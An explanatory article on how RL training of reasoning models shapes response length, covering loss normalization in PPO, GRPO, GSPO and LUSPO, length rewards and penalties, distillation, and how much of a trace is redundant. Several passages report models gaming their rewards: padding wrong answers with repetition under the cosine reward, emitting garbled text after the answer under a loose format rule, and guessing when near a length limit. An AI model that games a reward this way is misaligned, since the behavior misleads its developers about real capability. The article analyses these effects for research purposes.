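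With a reward of R = −1, the average loss is 0.2 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.02 for one of 1,000. With R = +1, it is −0.2 and −0.02. The longer response has the lower loss when the reward is negative, and the shorter one does when it is positive, so Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO encourages long responses in the first case and short ones in the second. With λ = 1, the main term no longer depends on length, but errors in the critic's estimates add up over the response and can make training unstable.

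The way credit is spread across tokens explains long responses better than their low loss does. The lengths in a batch are already fixed when the update begins, so a low loss for long responses does not in itself make a model write them. But a token 100 places before the end gets less than 1% of R, so a final penalty falls almost entirely on the last few dozen tokens, including the one that ends the response. A token that postpones the end by 900 tokens gets almost none of the penalty. The update therefore favors postponing the end, and would do so even without the division by length. An accurate critic would prevent this, because it would already predict the failure and R would be zero. The theorem excludes that case by assuming that R has the same sign as the reward.

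Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response earned a reward of −0.5, and responses grew longer as the loss fell. By their formula, the loss on failures falls when responses get longer for any reason, so the correlation is weaker evidence that minimizing the loss drives length than they claim when they call it direct. The growth itself is better evidence, because a constant reward doesn't favor longer responses, so the cause probably lies in how PPO turned that reward into updates.

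GRPO had the opposite effect on the same model when it was trained on four unsolvable olympiad problems. Every advantage was zero, so only the penalty for drifting from the reference model remained, and responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues suggest this happened because shorter responses incur a smaller penalty. That can't be the whole explanation, since the penalty is zero at any length when the model is identical to its reference copy. But the result shows that length can change greatly without any information from the reward.

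### A second phase on eight problems

Fatemi and colleagues used the PPO analysis to derive a two-phase way to shorten the reasoning. A model first trains on hard problems, where frequent failures lengthen its responses. It then trains on a few problems that it can sometimes solve, where positive rewards should shorten them. They treated existing models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as having completed the first phase, and ran the second with PPO on eight difficult problems from MATH. The reward was +1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for no boxed answer, with no term for length.

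| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| 1.5B, AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-STEM | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |
| 7B, MATH500 | 92.9% | 90.3% | 3,718 | 2,041 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 51.7% | 10,510 | 6,632 |
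| 7B, AMC 2023 | 89.4% | 88.1% | 5,674 | 3,220 |
| 7B, MMLU-STEM | 50.7% | 58.1% | 1,093 | 701 |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, responses became 54% shorter for the smaller model and 40% shorter for the larger one. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and engineering. Accuracy fell on the mathematics benchmarks in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. Fatemi and colleagues had picked the versions of the models that gave the shortest responses at a reasonable accuracy, and other versions from the same training were more accurate.

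The result shows that a small amount of training without a length penalty can make responses much shorter, but it does not establish that λ was responsible. Before the second phase, these models' wrong responses were much longer than their correct ones, so the outcome reward alone could have favored shorter reasoning. In a separate experiment on three sets of AIME problems of different difficulty, responses also got shorter as accuracy rose, both under PPO and under GRPO, which does not use λ.

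### Why GSPO shortens responses more strongly

In some models, the division has shortened responses to the point of harming the reasoning. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a 2025 successor to GRPO, replaces the separate ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole rollout:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

Here π_θ(o_i | q) is the probability that the current model writes the whole rollout o_i in response to the question q, and π_old is the same probability for the model that wrote it. GSPO's importance ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it contains the exponent 1/|o_i|. The objective doesn't explicitly divide by length, but differentiating the ratio turns that exponent into a factor, and each token's gradient is again weighted in proportion to A_i/|o_i|.

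GSPO should then have the same bias as GRPO. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) attribute the bias's stronger effect in GSPO to clipping. In GRPO, clipping removes individual tokens from the update, and the contributions of correct and wrong rollouts stay roughly balanced. GSPO removes whole rollouts, so many more tokens are lost. In their setup, a wrong rollout is removed when its ratio falls by 0.002, but a correct one is removed only when its ratio rises by 0.0025. More wrong rollouts than correct ones are removed, so the correct ones dominate the update, and dividing by length favors shorter responses among them.

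In training runs with otherwise identical settings, the responses of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. LUSPO, a proposed remedy, multiplies each rollout's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. On two text-only models, LUSPO's responses were about one and a half times as long as GSPO's and more accurate.

| Model | Measure | GSPO | LUSPO |
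|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average response, in tokens | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy on MATH500 | 71.0% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Average response, in tokens | 6,757 | 11,014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Accuracy on AIME 2025 | 59.2% | 76.3% |

The comparison supports the claim that the division shortened these models' responses, since LUSPO changes nothing else. No run isolates the clipping, so its role is less certain. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics problems to the image model's training set, its responses grew even under GSPO, so a reward that favors longer reasoning can evidently outweigh the bias. The reward in these experiments also penalized responses near the maximum length, so responses grew under LUSPO despite some pressure to stay short.

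*ReSPO* (2026) describes a further problem with GSPO's exponent. The ratio is supposed to correct for the difference between the current model and the older version that wrote the rollout, but the exponent makes the correction depend on length. If every token has become about 0.1% more likely, a rollout of 100 tokens is about 1.1 times as likely as before and one of 1,000 tokens is about 2.7 times as likely, but GSPO assigns both the same ratio, 1.001.

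### Why both kinds of loss get the blame for long text

Responses stopped growing when Dr. GRPO removed the division by response length, but became longer when LUSPO removed it. These results are compatible because the division pushes failed rollouts toward more text and successful ones toward less. Removing it therefore shortens the reasoning if the failures have the larger effect, and lengthens it if the successes do, as is apparently the case under GSPO's clipping. Either way, length then depends more on the reward.

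Some researchers also make the opposite complaint, that giving every token the same advantage lets long responses contribute too much. This complaint is about the total weight of a rollout, whereas the stopping example was about the weight of a token. For a group that consists of one rollout of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, the weights are:

| Loss | Each token, short rollout | Each token, long rollout | Whole short rollout | Whole long rollout |
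|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Token-level | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

(The token-level loss here divides by the 1,100 tokens in the group. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, which gives the same proportions within a group but does not shrink the update for a group of long rollouts.)

A token-level loss does not by itself favor continuing. In the stopping example, both options would get the same push and c would not move. But long rollouts have more influence on everything the model learns, so the effect depends on which rollouts are long. If one parameter sets the chance of continuing at every token, the expected push on it is toward longer reasoning when correct rollouts are longer on average than wrong ones, and toward shorter reasoning when they are shorter. Someone watching the reasoning lengthen during training could easily blame the loss, even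 though the lengthening follows from the reward.

Some tasks benefit from not dividing the loss by response length. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to list the objects in crowded images. A good response covering some 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while one that stops early may be a tenth as long. Dividing by length pushed the model toward listing too few objects, so its developers divided by a constant instead, as in Dr. GRPO. *Learning When to Think* (2026) uses a token-level loss for a model that chooses between a brief and a long mode of reasoning. Dividing by length would have weakened the gradients for the long mode, which handles the hardest problems.

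The drawback of a token-level loss is that either the correct or the wrong rollouts can dominate the update. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loss weights each of the two sets by its average length. If half the rollouts are correct, with 3,000 tokens each, and the wrong ones have 10,000 each, the wrong rollouts supply 77% of the total weight, against 50% under a response-level loss. The paper's method, balanced aggregation, averages over all tokens in each set separately, then combines the two averages according to the number of rollouts in each set. Longer rollouts still get more weight within a set, but the wrong rollouts can't outweigh the correct ones just by being longer.

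They compared the three losses on two models and two sets of training problems, over 500 steps with 16 rollouts per question. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics and programming benchmarks at the end of training, from eight responses per problem.

| Model and training set | Response-level | Token-level | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
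| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The three losses reached peak accuracies within about 1.5 percentage points of one another in every setting, but accuracy usually fell further after the peak with the token-level loss. Huang and colleagues attribute the differences to rollout lengths. Lengths varied more in the Qwen2.5 model, so giving every rollout equal weight did more damage there. In the Qwen3 model, lengths varied less, but wrong rollouts were longer than correct ones by a wider margin, which is where a token-level loss is weakest. This explanation fits the peak accuracies better than the final ones, and it is tentative because it rests on only two models. The table ranks the losses by accuracy, so it doesn't show which of them produces the least padding.

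Giving different parts of a rollout different credit brings the same problem back. In *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model finds the first mistake in each wrong rollout, and the tokens before it get a higher advantage than those after it. A model could exploit this by writing a lot of correct but useless text before its mistake. To prevent this, *Cliff* gives the correct part of a failed rollout no bonus of its own and shifts all advantages so that they average zero over the tokens of the group. It also treats any rollout that exceeds the length limit as wrong from its first token.

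### Two properties that conflict

No choice of weights removes both complaints. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, calls the two properties at stake gradient correctness and length neutrality, and cites an analysis by Ding and others of when they are compatible. That analysis covers different classes of models and makes explicit assumptions about which behaviors a model can realize.

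For losses like GRPO's, a short argument shows the conflict. Define the properties as follows:

- Gradient correctness: the expected update points in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, for every question and reward.
- Length neutrality: every rollout with the same advantage has the same total weight, whatever its length.

Let w(L) be the weight per token in a rollout of length L. Length neutrality requires L·w(L) to be constant, so w(L) must be proportional to 1/L. Now suppose a rollout has already failed, other rollouts for the same question succeed, and the model can still produce a short or a long ending. The ending doesn't affect the reward, so a correct update must not push the model toward either one. By the padding formula with s₁ = s₀ = 0, the push is proportional to b(w₀ − w₁), where b > 0, so it vanishes only if the two weights are equal. Since the lengths can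 be anything, w(L) must be the same for all of them, which contradicts length neutrality unless all rollouts have the same length.

The argument applies when the whole question has a single baseline, as in GRPO. A critic that detected the failure would set b to zero at that point and remove this particular push, even with unequal weights. *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes avoiding the problem by training on pairs of responses of equal length, instead of correcting the loss afterwards.

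Giving up gradient correctness is often harmless, because an update can deviate from the best direction and still raise the success rate. Schwab works out when dividing by length fails to raise it. If all correct rollouts have one length and all wrong ones another, the division still improves success, however large the difference. It can reduce success when rollouts with the same result differ in length. In one example, a model succeeds in 100 steps 80% of the time, succeeds in one step 10% of the time, and fails after 100 steps 10% of the time. Dividing by length gives the short success so much weight that the long one becomes less likely. Some of the lost probability goes to failure, and the expected success rate falls. With these probabilities, this happens only if the long success is more than about 33 times as long as the short one.

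Such a drop in reward can be temporary. In Schwab's simulation of a branching process, training with the division lowered the expected reward at first, but the reward later recovered and exceeded that of training without the division.

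## Do developers train for long reasoning on purpose?

Some developers do. Tang, Cao and colleagues, from the Chinese company Ant Group and three universities, trained Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), they explain that they chose a token-level loss because base models tend to write short responses and they wanted longer ones. This caused problems, and they later had to undo part of the effect.

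### Ring-Zero: lengthen first, trim later

Like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model started from a pretrained base model and had no example traces to imitate. Each rollout could earn one point for a correct answer and one for the required format, so the reward had no term for length. Two training settings did favour long responses. The token-level loss gave long correct rollouts more weight, and the maximum rollout length started at 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64,000.

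Responses grew and accuracy rose, but the traces filled with redundant steps and circular arguments. The length also made training unstable. The program that writes the rollouts and the one that computes the updates calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. According to Tang and colleagues, very long responses widened this gap until training was at risk of collapse.

The developers dealt with both problems through self-distillation. They had the first-stage model write several responses to each question, kept the shortest correct one, and deleted the passages the model identified as redundant. They fine-tuned the original base model on these shortened traces, then resumed reinforcement learning with a response-level loss because they expected a token-level loss to make the responses grow without limit. In a final stage, they sorted the questions by difficulty into three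 groups, each with its own length limit and system prompt, so that users can now choose how long the model reasons.

The table gives accuracy on two American mathematics competitions, and the average response length where the paper reports it.

| Stage | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reinforcement learning stage | 84.2% | 66.2% | – |
| Self-distillation | 88.1% | 71.2% | – |
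| Second reinforcement learning stage | 92.5% | 78.1% | – |
| Third stage, low setting | 68.8% | 52.5% | 2,353 |
| Third stage, medium setting | 90.8% | 74.1% | 8,085 |
| Third stage, high setting | 91.4% | 78.4% | 20,817 |

Accuracy rose after the trimming, so the model evidently did not need the deleted text. The gain may have other causes, because self-distillation also filtered out wrong responses and gave the model a fresh start. The last two rows suggest that the value of long reasoning depends on the problem. The high setting uses more than twice as many tokens as the medium setting, and it scores 0.6 percentage points higher on AIME but 4.3 points higher on the harder HMMT.

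### Longer responses to questions already solved

Tang and colleagues tested their design choices on a smaller sister model with 104 billion parameters. Its responses grew substantially longer under the token-level loss but stayed about the same length under the response-level loss. Their choice of loss therefore had the intended effect, at least at that size.

Liu and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in much smaller models. Both results can be right, because dividing by length affects successful and failed rollouts in opposite ways, and which effect is larger can vary by model.

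Responses also grew longer where the extra length wasn't useful. Tang and colleagues tracked simple questions that the model got right at the first attempt, and found that its responses to them kept getting longer as training went on. They call this length inertia. They attribute it to a token-level loss that gives longer responses more credit, which makes writing more the safe way to collect reward.

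That explanation is incomplete. When every rollout on a question succeeds, that question doesn't change the model under either loss. Responses to such questions must therefore grow longer because of training on harder ones, where long responses succeed and are weighted heavily. Tang and colleagues deliberately trained for long reasoning on hard problems, and the padding on easy problems was a byproduct of the same choice.

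Tang and colleagues also compared windows of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. With the larger window, responses were nearly twice as long on average, but the reward was only marginally higher. They conclude that the model gets wordier on all problems instead of saving the space for difficult ones. These averages can't establish that, since a few hard problems could account for the small gain. The measurements on solved questions are better evidence.

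A window acts as a length penalty even when the reward has no such term, because a response that runs into the limit is cut off before its answer and loses its points. Tang and colleagues describe a side effect they call context anxiety, in which the model drops its argument and guesses as it nears what it seems to treat as its limit. One problem is to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with a main diagonal drawn. The model starts to count, finds it complex and, "given the time I've invested and the ambiguity", settles on 20. The correct number is 110, because each of the 11 horizontal lines forms a triangle with the diagonal and any one of the 10 vertical lines that cross the diagonal at a different point. Guessing still made sense under the reward, since a well-formatted wrong answer earns one point and an unfinished argument earns none.

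### What a loose format rule allows

Tang and colleagues found that the wording of a format reward matters, even though the reward doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning. Their first version only required the model to mark off its reasoning in the response. The model's responses quickly grew longer while its reward stayed flat. The team read the responses and found endless garbled text after the answer.

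The second, stricter version of the rule required separate markers around the reasoning and the answer, and the response had to end immediately after the last marker. A response that continued past that marker lost its credit, and the garbled text disappeared. Tang and colleagues used this stricter rule in all stages.

The loose rule did not penalize the garbled text, which can explain why the text was there but not why it grew so fast. The token-level loss is a plausible cause of the fast growth. A correct response that ends in a long stretch of garbled text has more tokens, so it gets more weight in the loss, and each of those tokens gets a positive advantage. No experiment separates the effect of the rule from the effect of the loss.

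Other format rules require a minimum amount of reasoning, like the 100-character rule mentioned earlier. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward for a small model that reads images and text. If the reasoning steps are too brief, the reward for the answer shrinks to a tenth. The developers also penalized length in correct responses to curb overthinking, so they wanted reasoning that was neither very short nor very long.

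### Paying for length directly

The best-known explicit reward for length began as an attempt to control length. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. Both had first been trained to imitate traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. When the only reward was 1 for a correct answer, both models' responses grew until many no longer fit in the 16,000-token context window, and accuracy fell.

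Yeo and colleagues then made the reward depend on length. They wanted short correct responses to score higher than long correct ones, and short wrong responses to score lower than long wrong ones, so that the model would think for longer when it was less likely to be right. Their cosine reward for a response of ℓ tokens is

$$R(\ell) = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi \ell}{L}\right)$$

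where L is the maximum length, r₀ is the reward for a response of length zero, and r_L is the value that the reward approaches near the limit. In the main experiments, r₀ and r_L were 2 and 1 for correct answers, and −10 and 0 for wrong ones. A response that hit the limit got −10. (The formula in the paper's appendix has the two end values the wrong way round. *AAPO* (2025), which reuses the reward, prints it correctly.)

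With a limit of 14,336 tokens, the rewards are:

| Response length | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 14,336 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 14,336 | −10.00 | −10.00 |

In training runs on the Llama model, the cosine reward kept response length and accuracy much steadier than the plain reward did, and the model scored better on benchmarks afterwards.

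The weakness is visible in the table. A wrong answer can gain almost 10 points from extra length, while a correct one can lose only 1. Suppose that extra text does nothing for the chance p of being right, and write x for (1 + cos(πℓ/L))/2, which falls from 1 to 0 as the response gets longer. The expected reward is

$$p(1+x) - 10(1-p)x = p + (11p - 10)\,x$$

If p is below 10/11, or about 91%, the coefficient of x is negative and the expected reward rises with length, even if the added text is useless. On a question that the model gets right half the time, padding a very short response almost to the length limit raises the expected reward from −4 to 0.5.

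Yeo and colleagues observed this kind of gaming. After enough training, the model lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself, without getting better at solving them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which they had treated as a sign that it was trying another approach. They also noticed that the pressure toward length was stronger when training accuracy was low, as the formula predicts.

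They countered with a repetition penalty, which subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each token in any 40-token sequence that had already occurred in the response. The traces got shorter and benchmark results improved. The penalty worked best when it was concentrated near the repeated text. They did this with a discount factor, a number that shrinks a reward or penalty with each token of distance. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 55.7% with no discount on either the penalty or the answer reward, and 58.0% with a factor of 0.999 on the penalty alone.

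When Yeo and colleagues discounted the answer reward as well, using a factor of 0.99 for both, accuracy fell to 47.9%, below the 50.4% from before reinforcement learning. With that factor, a token 500 places before the end receives less than 1% of the final reward, so early steps toward a solution get almost no credit. The model switched approaches more often and dropped each one quickly. Training had not rewarded this switching, so the wasted text was also a byproduct.

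In another test, correct answers received a reward between 0 and 10 that increased with the length of the response, and wrong answers received 0. Responses rapidly grew much longer, and the model more often failed to finish within its context window.

### Later rewards and the turn to penalties

Microsoft used a gentler version to train Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a released 14-billion-parameter model. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes the reward as encouraging the model to keep its response short when the answer is correct and "provoking it to think more" when the answer is wrong. Wrong responses lost points for brevity only below 3,702 tokens, and correct ones lost points for length only above 25,600. Between those lengths the accuracy reward did not penalize padding, so a correct answer after 4,000 tokens scored the same on it as one after 25,000. But the model had little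 reason to pad a hopeless attempt to its limit. A separate term penalized repetition.

*Gazal-R1* (2025), on medical reasoning, used Yeo and colleagues' cosine reward, and the model's responses gradually got longer. Its developers took this as a sign of more thorough reasoning, but the growth alone is weak evidence of that because the reward scores longer wrong answers higher than shorter ones.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) defend long reasoning most openly, in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*. They argue that a model has to write a long trace to explore many ideas, but rarely samples long traces by itself. Their reward sets a target length for each question, equal to the length of the original model's response plus a fixed increment. A wrong response shorter than the target loses points in proportion to the shortfall, about 0.1 for every 3,000 tokens. Correct responses can be any length.

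Wang and colleagues support their claim that length and exploration go together with a correlation above 0.96 between the length of responses and the number of distinct ten-token sequences in them. Such a correlation is almost inevitable, since longer texts have room for more sequences. Their training results are more informative. With the length reward alone, accuracy rose but the share of distinct sequences fell, because the model often met its target by repeating itself. They added a penalty for sequences that occur more than ten times. With both the reward and the penalty, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 53.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for the same training without either.

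So rewarding length on purpose can produce useful reasoning as well as padding. The repetition penalties remove only the crudest padding. The one in *ReasonXL* (2026), a project on reasoning in different languages, applies to loops of up to five tokens, single tokens that make up more than 15% of the text, and runs of identical characters. A trace that derives the same result a dozen times in different words, like the one for log x², could pass all three checks.

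Many other developers now use the reward to shorten reasoning. *DLER* (2025) describes the usual method, which adds a length term to the correctness score and lowers that term as responses get longer. In the simplest version, any response over a fixed limit scores zero. *T²PO* (2026) describes a reward that favours short correct responses and also penalizes long wrong ones. This reverses the cosine reward's treatment of wrong responses and removes the incentive to pad an attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

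Length penalties can also cause problems. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with six rollouts, three of them correct. Without a penalty, the correct ones each have an advantage of 1. If a length penalty lowers their rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, the longest one falls below the group's average, and its advantage becomes −0.17. Training then discourages a correct solution because it was long. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that accuracy under a length penalty can collapse abruptly as responses get shorter, often early in training. It describes one remedy, GRPO-λ, which applies the penalty only to questions where a large enough share of the rollouts is correct. Another method, LCPO, puts a token budget in the prompt and rewards the model for keeping to it.

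A carefully designed length penalty can make responses much shorter without lowering accuracy. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over six benchmarks, response length fell from 9,988 to 4,367 tokens and accuracy rose from 42.3% to 46.5%. A plain penalty on the length of the whole response gave 5,146 tokens and 42.6% accuracy.

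### Phrases that were there before the training

Developers can plan for long reasoning without planning its wording. Liu and colleagues found "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking" in a response that DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote before any reinforcement learning. They also counted self-reflection phrases in 40,000 responses from several base models. Qwen2.5 models favoured phrases like "double-check" and "recheck", Llama models often wrote "think again", and DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate" or "re-examine". Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in the pretraining data explain this variation.

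Yeo and colleagues searched for the origin of such phrases in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages that developers often use for pretraining. Many matches came from discussion forums, where several people propose approaches, object and correct one another. Human dialogue is therefore a plausible source, although Yeo and colleagues caution that forums are common in OpenWebMath anyway. Tang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the slang in their model's traces, which includes "brain fart", "wing it" and "nailed it".

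Reinforcement learning doesn't always make phrases like "wait", "alternatively" and "recheck" more frequent. When Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without example traces, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but these phrases did not become noticeably more common. In that run, training seems to have allowed the phrases without reinforcing them. The responses first got shorter and then longer again, without ever exceeding the base model's original length. As they grew longer, the model moved back toward its reference copy, so Yeo and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from that copy pulled the model back to its old, longer style. The increase in length may therefore not be a sign that the model was learning to think.

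The phrases are also a poor sign of useful checking. Liu and colleagues took questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. The comparison may understate the benefit of reflection, because a model could reflect more often when its attempt is already going badly.

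### What a student copies from its teacher

In distillation, developers choose the style of a trace when they choose the teacher. Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on more than 1.4 million examples with responses from OpenAI's o3-mini. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, o3-mini at medium effort worked about as well as DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher but used fewer tokens. At high effort it was a better teacher, and the student's responses were longer. Microsoft chose high effort and extended the model's context to 32,000 tokens to make room. In the system message used for training, Microsoft also asked for "reassessment, reflection, backtracing, and iteration". Both the examples and the instructions therefore trained Phi-4-reasoning to go back over its steps.

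The student began using reasoning markers very early in fine-tuning, while its accuracy improved throughout. Its responses got slightly shorter over the same period, so imitating long traces did not cause the growth in length that Tang and colleagues saw in reinforcement learning.

Yeo and colleagues varied the teacher's traces more systematically. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on either long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview or short ones from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, keeping only traces with correct answers. With short traces, accuracy on MATH-500 levelled off below 55%. With long ones, it passed 70% and was still rising. Reinforcement learning then added more than 3 points to the models trained on long traces and almost nothing to the others. These results would give a developer good reason to prefer long traces. The two sets of traces differ in more than length, though, so the experiment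 doesn't show that length caused the improvement.

In a second comparison, Yeo and colleagues used two sets of long traces produced in different ways, each with about 200,000 examples. One set again came from QwQ-32B-Preview. They assembled the other from separate steps. They prompted an ordinary model to clarify the problem, break it down and solve one part at a time, and had the stronger o1-mini write the reflections. The prompts told the models to begin new ideas with "Alternatively".

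| Traces and training | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled, fine-tuning only | 48.2% | 18.1% |
| From QwQ, fine-tuning only | 54.1% | 32.0% |
| Assembled, with reinforcement learning | 52.4% | 19.2% |
| From QwQ, with reinforcement learning | 59.4% | 34.6% |

The assembled traces had the length, the reflections and the typical phrases, but the student still learned less from them than from the QwQ traces. Outward form therefore doesn't fully explain why the QwQ traces were better training material.

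Models can also learn well from shorter traces. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 100,000 traces from their own model, whose responses to AIME problems were less than half as long as those of four other recent models. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored 78.4%, compared with 72.6% for the version DeepSeek distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with 800,000 examples. Tang and colleagues' newer teacher model was also more accurate than DeepSeek-R1, which may explain much of the difference.

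A student model can even copy text that no longer serves its original purpose. Microsoft added detailed safety guidelines to the teacher's prompts to produce safe example responses. It then removed the guidelines from the prompts before fine-tuning Phi-4-reasoning, so that the student would learn to follow them without being told. Variations of the guidelines still tend to appear in the student's reasoning traces.

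## How much of the reasoning can be removed without losing the answer?

Student models that learn from shorter traces can do as well as those that learn from longer ones, which suggests that much of the text is unnecessary. Zhai and colleagues measured how much by cutting finished traces short. They gave four reasoning models 60 school word problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500, which has five levels of difficulty. Each model wrote three traces per problem, each limited to 8,192 tokens. The results cover only the 1,880 of 2,520 traces that led to the right answer.

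### Cutting a finished trace

A program first split each trace into steps. It started a new step at every blank line and before any sentence that opened with a word like "So", "Wait" or "Alternatively", and it merged fragments of fewer than 12 words into the step before. For forced answering, the program kept the first k steps, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and added the words "The final answer is" with an open box. The model had at most 64 tokens to fill the box, which left little room for further reasoning.

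The critical point k* is the smallest k, starting from 1, at which the model fills the box correctly. For a trace of N steps, the redundancy ratio is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}$$

The log x² trace has 86 steps and a critical point of 1, so its ratio is 1 − 1/86, or 98.8%. The number-base trace needs all 45 steps, so its ratio is zero. A third trace, on seating people around a table, has 141 steps and a ratio of 99.3%.

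Zhai and colleagues repeated the measurement by having a different model, GPT-4o-mini, answer from the same prefixes. GPT-4o-mini does not produce a separate reasoning trace.

| Model and benchmark | Average steps | Median k* | Ratio, own model | Ratio, outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, GSM8K | 12.0 | 1 | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 21.3 | 2 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 23.0 | 1 | 92.5% | 59.7% |
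| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 46.1 | 1 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 5.5 | 1 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 32.4 | 5 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, GSM8K | 16.4 | 1 | 90.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, MATH-500 | 61.6 | 1 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

Between 61% and 93% of the steps were redundant, judged by the models' own answers. At the hardest level of MATH-500, the redundant share ranged from 46% for the distilled model to 85% for QwQ-32B. Harder problems needed more text. DeepSeek-R1's critical point rose from an average of 1.6 steps at the easiest level to 19.0 at the hardest. Its traces also grew longer, so the redundant share fell only from 71.5% to 58.9%.

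These measurements don't depend on the paper's flawed theorem about endless reasoning, but the exact numbers are less certain than they look. The paper's main results report 69.0% for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500. When the paper checks its rule for splitting traces, it gets about 76% and says this matches the reported value.

### What the redundancy ratio leaves out

Finding the critical point requires the reference answer, which isn't available when the model answers a new question. Zhai and colleagues also tried a rule that doesn't need the answer, which stops DeepSeek-R1 once two consecutive steps mention the same number. The rule cut the text by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because DeepSeek-R1 often restates an intermediate value before the last calculation. The ratio therefore measures how much text was unnecessary in hindsight, which is more than anyone could have safely cut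 while the model was writing.

The ratio also counts from the first prefix that gives a correct answer, even if later prefixes give wrong ones. Suppose the forced answer in a ten-step trace is right after step 1, wrong after steps 2 to 5, and right from step 6 on. The ratio is 90%, but the answer is stable only for the last 40% of the trace. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether the model can give the right answer at some point from whether the answer stays right from then on. The difference matters in practice because *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found about three brief changes of answer per trace on questions with numerical or multiple-choice answers.

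In a longer trace, a forced answer has more chances to be right by luck before the model has settled on the correct answer. Suppose the model settles at step 50 of a 60-step trace, and each earlier forced answer has an independent 5% chance of being right. The first correct answer then comes after about 18 steps on average, so about 69% of the steps come after it, although only 17% come after the model has settled. Forced answers from neighbouring prefixes are far from independent, so the real effect is probably smaller.

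Leaving out wrong answers also affects the result. The sample excludes traces in which the model stopped because it was confident, but a further check would have caught a mistake. It also excludes traces that hit the 8,192-token limit before reaching an answer, which are likely to come from hard problems. However, it also excludes traces in which the model reached the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one, where stopping earlier would have helped.

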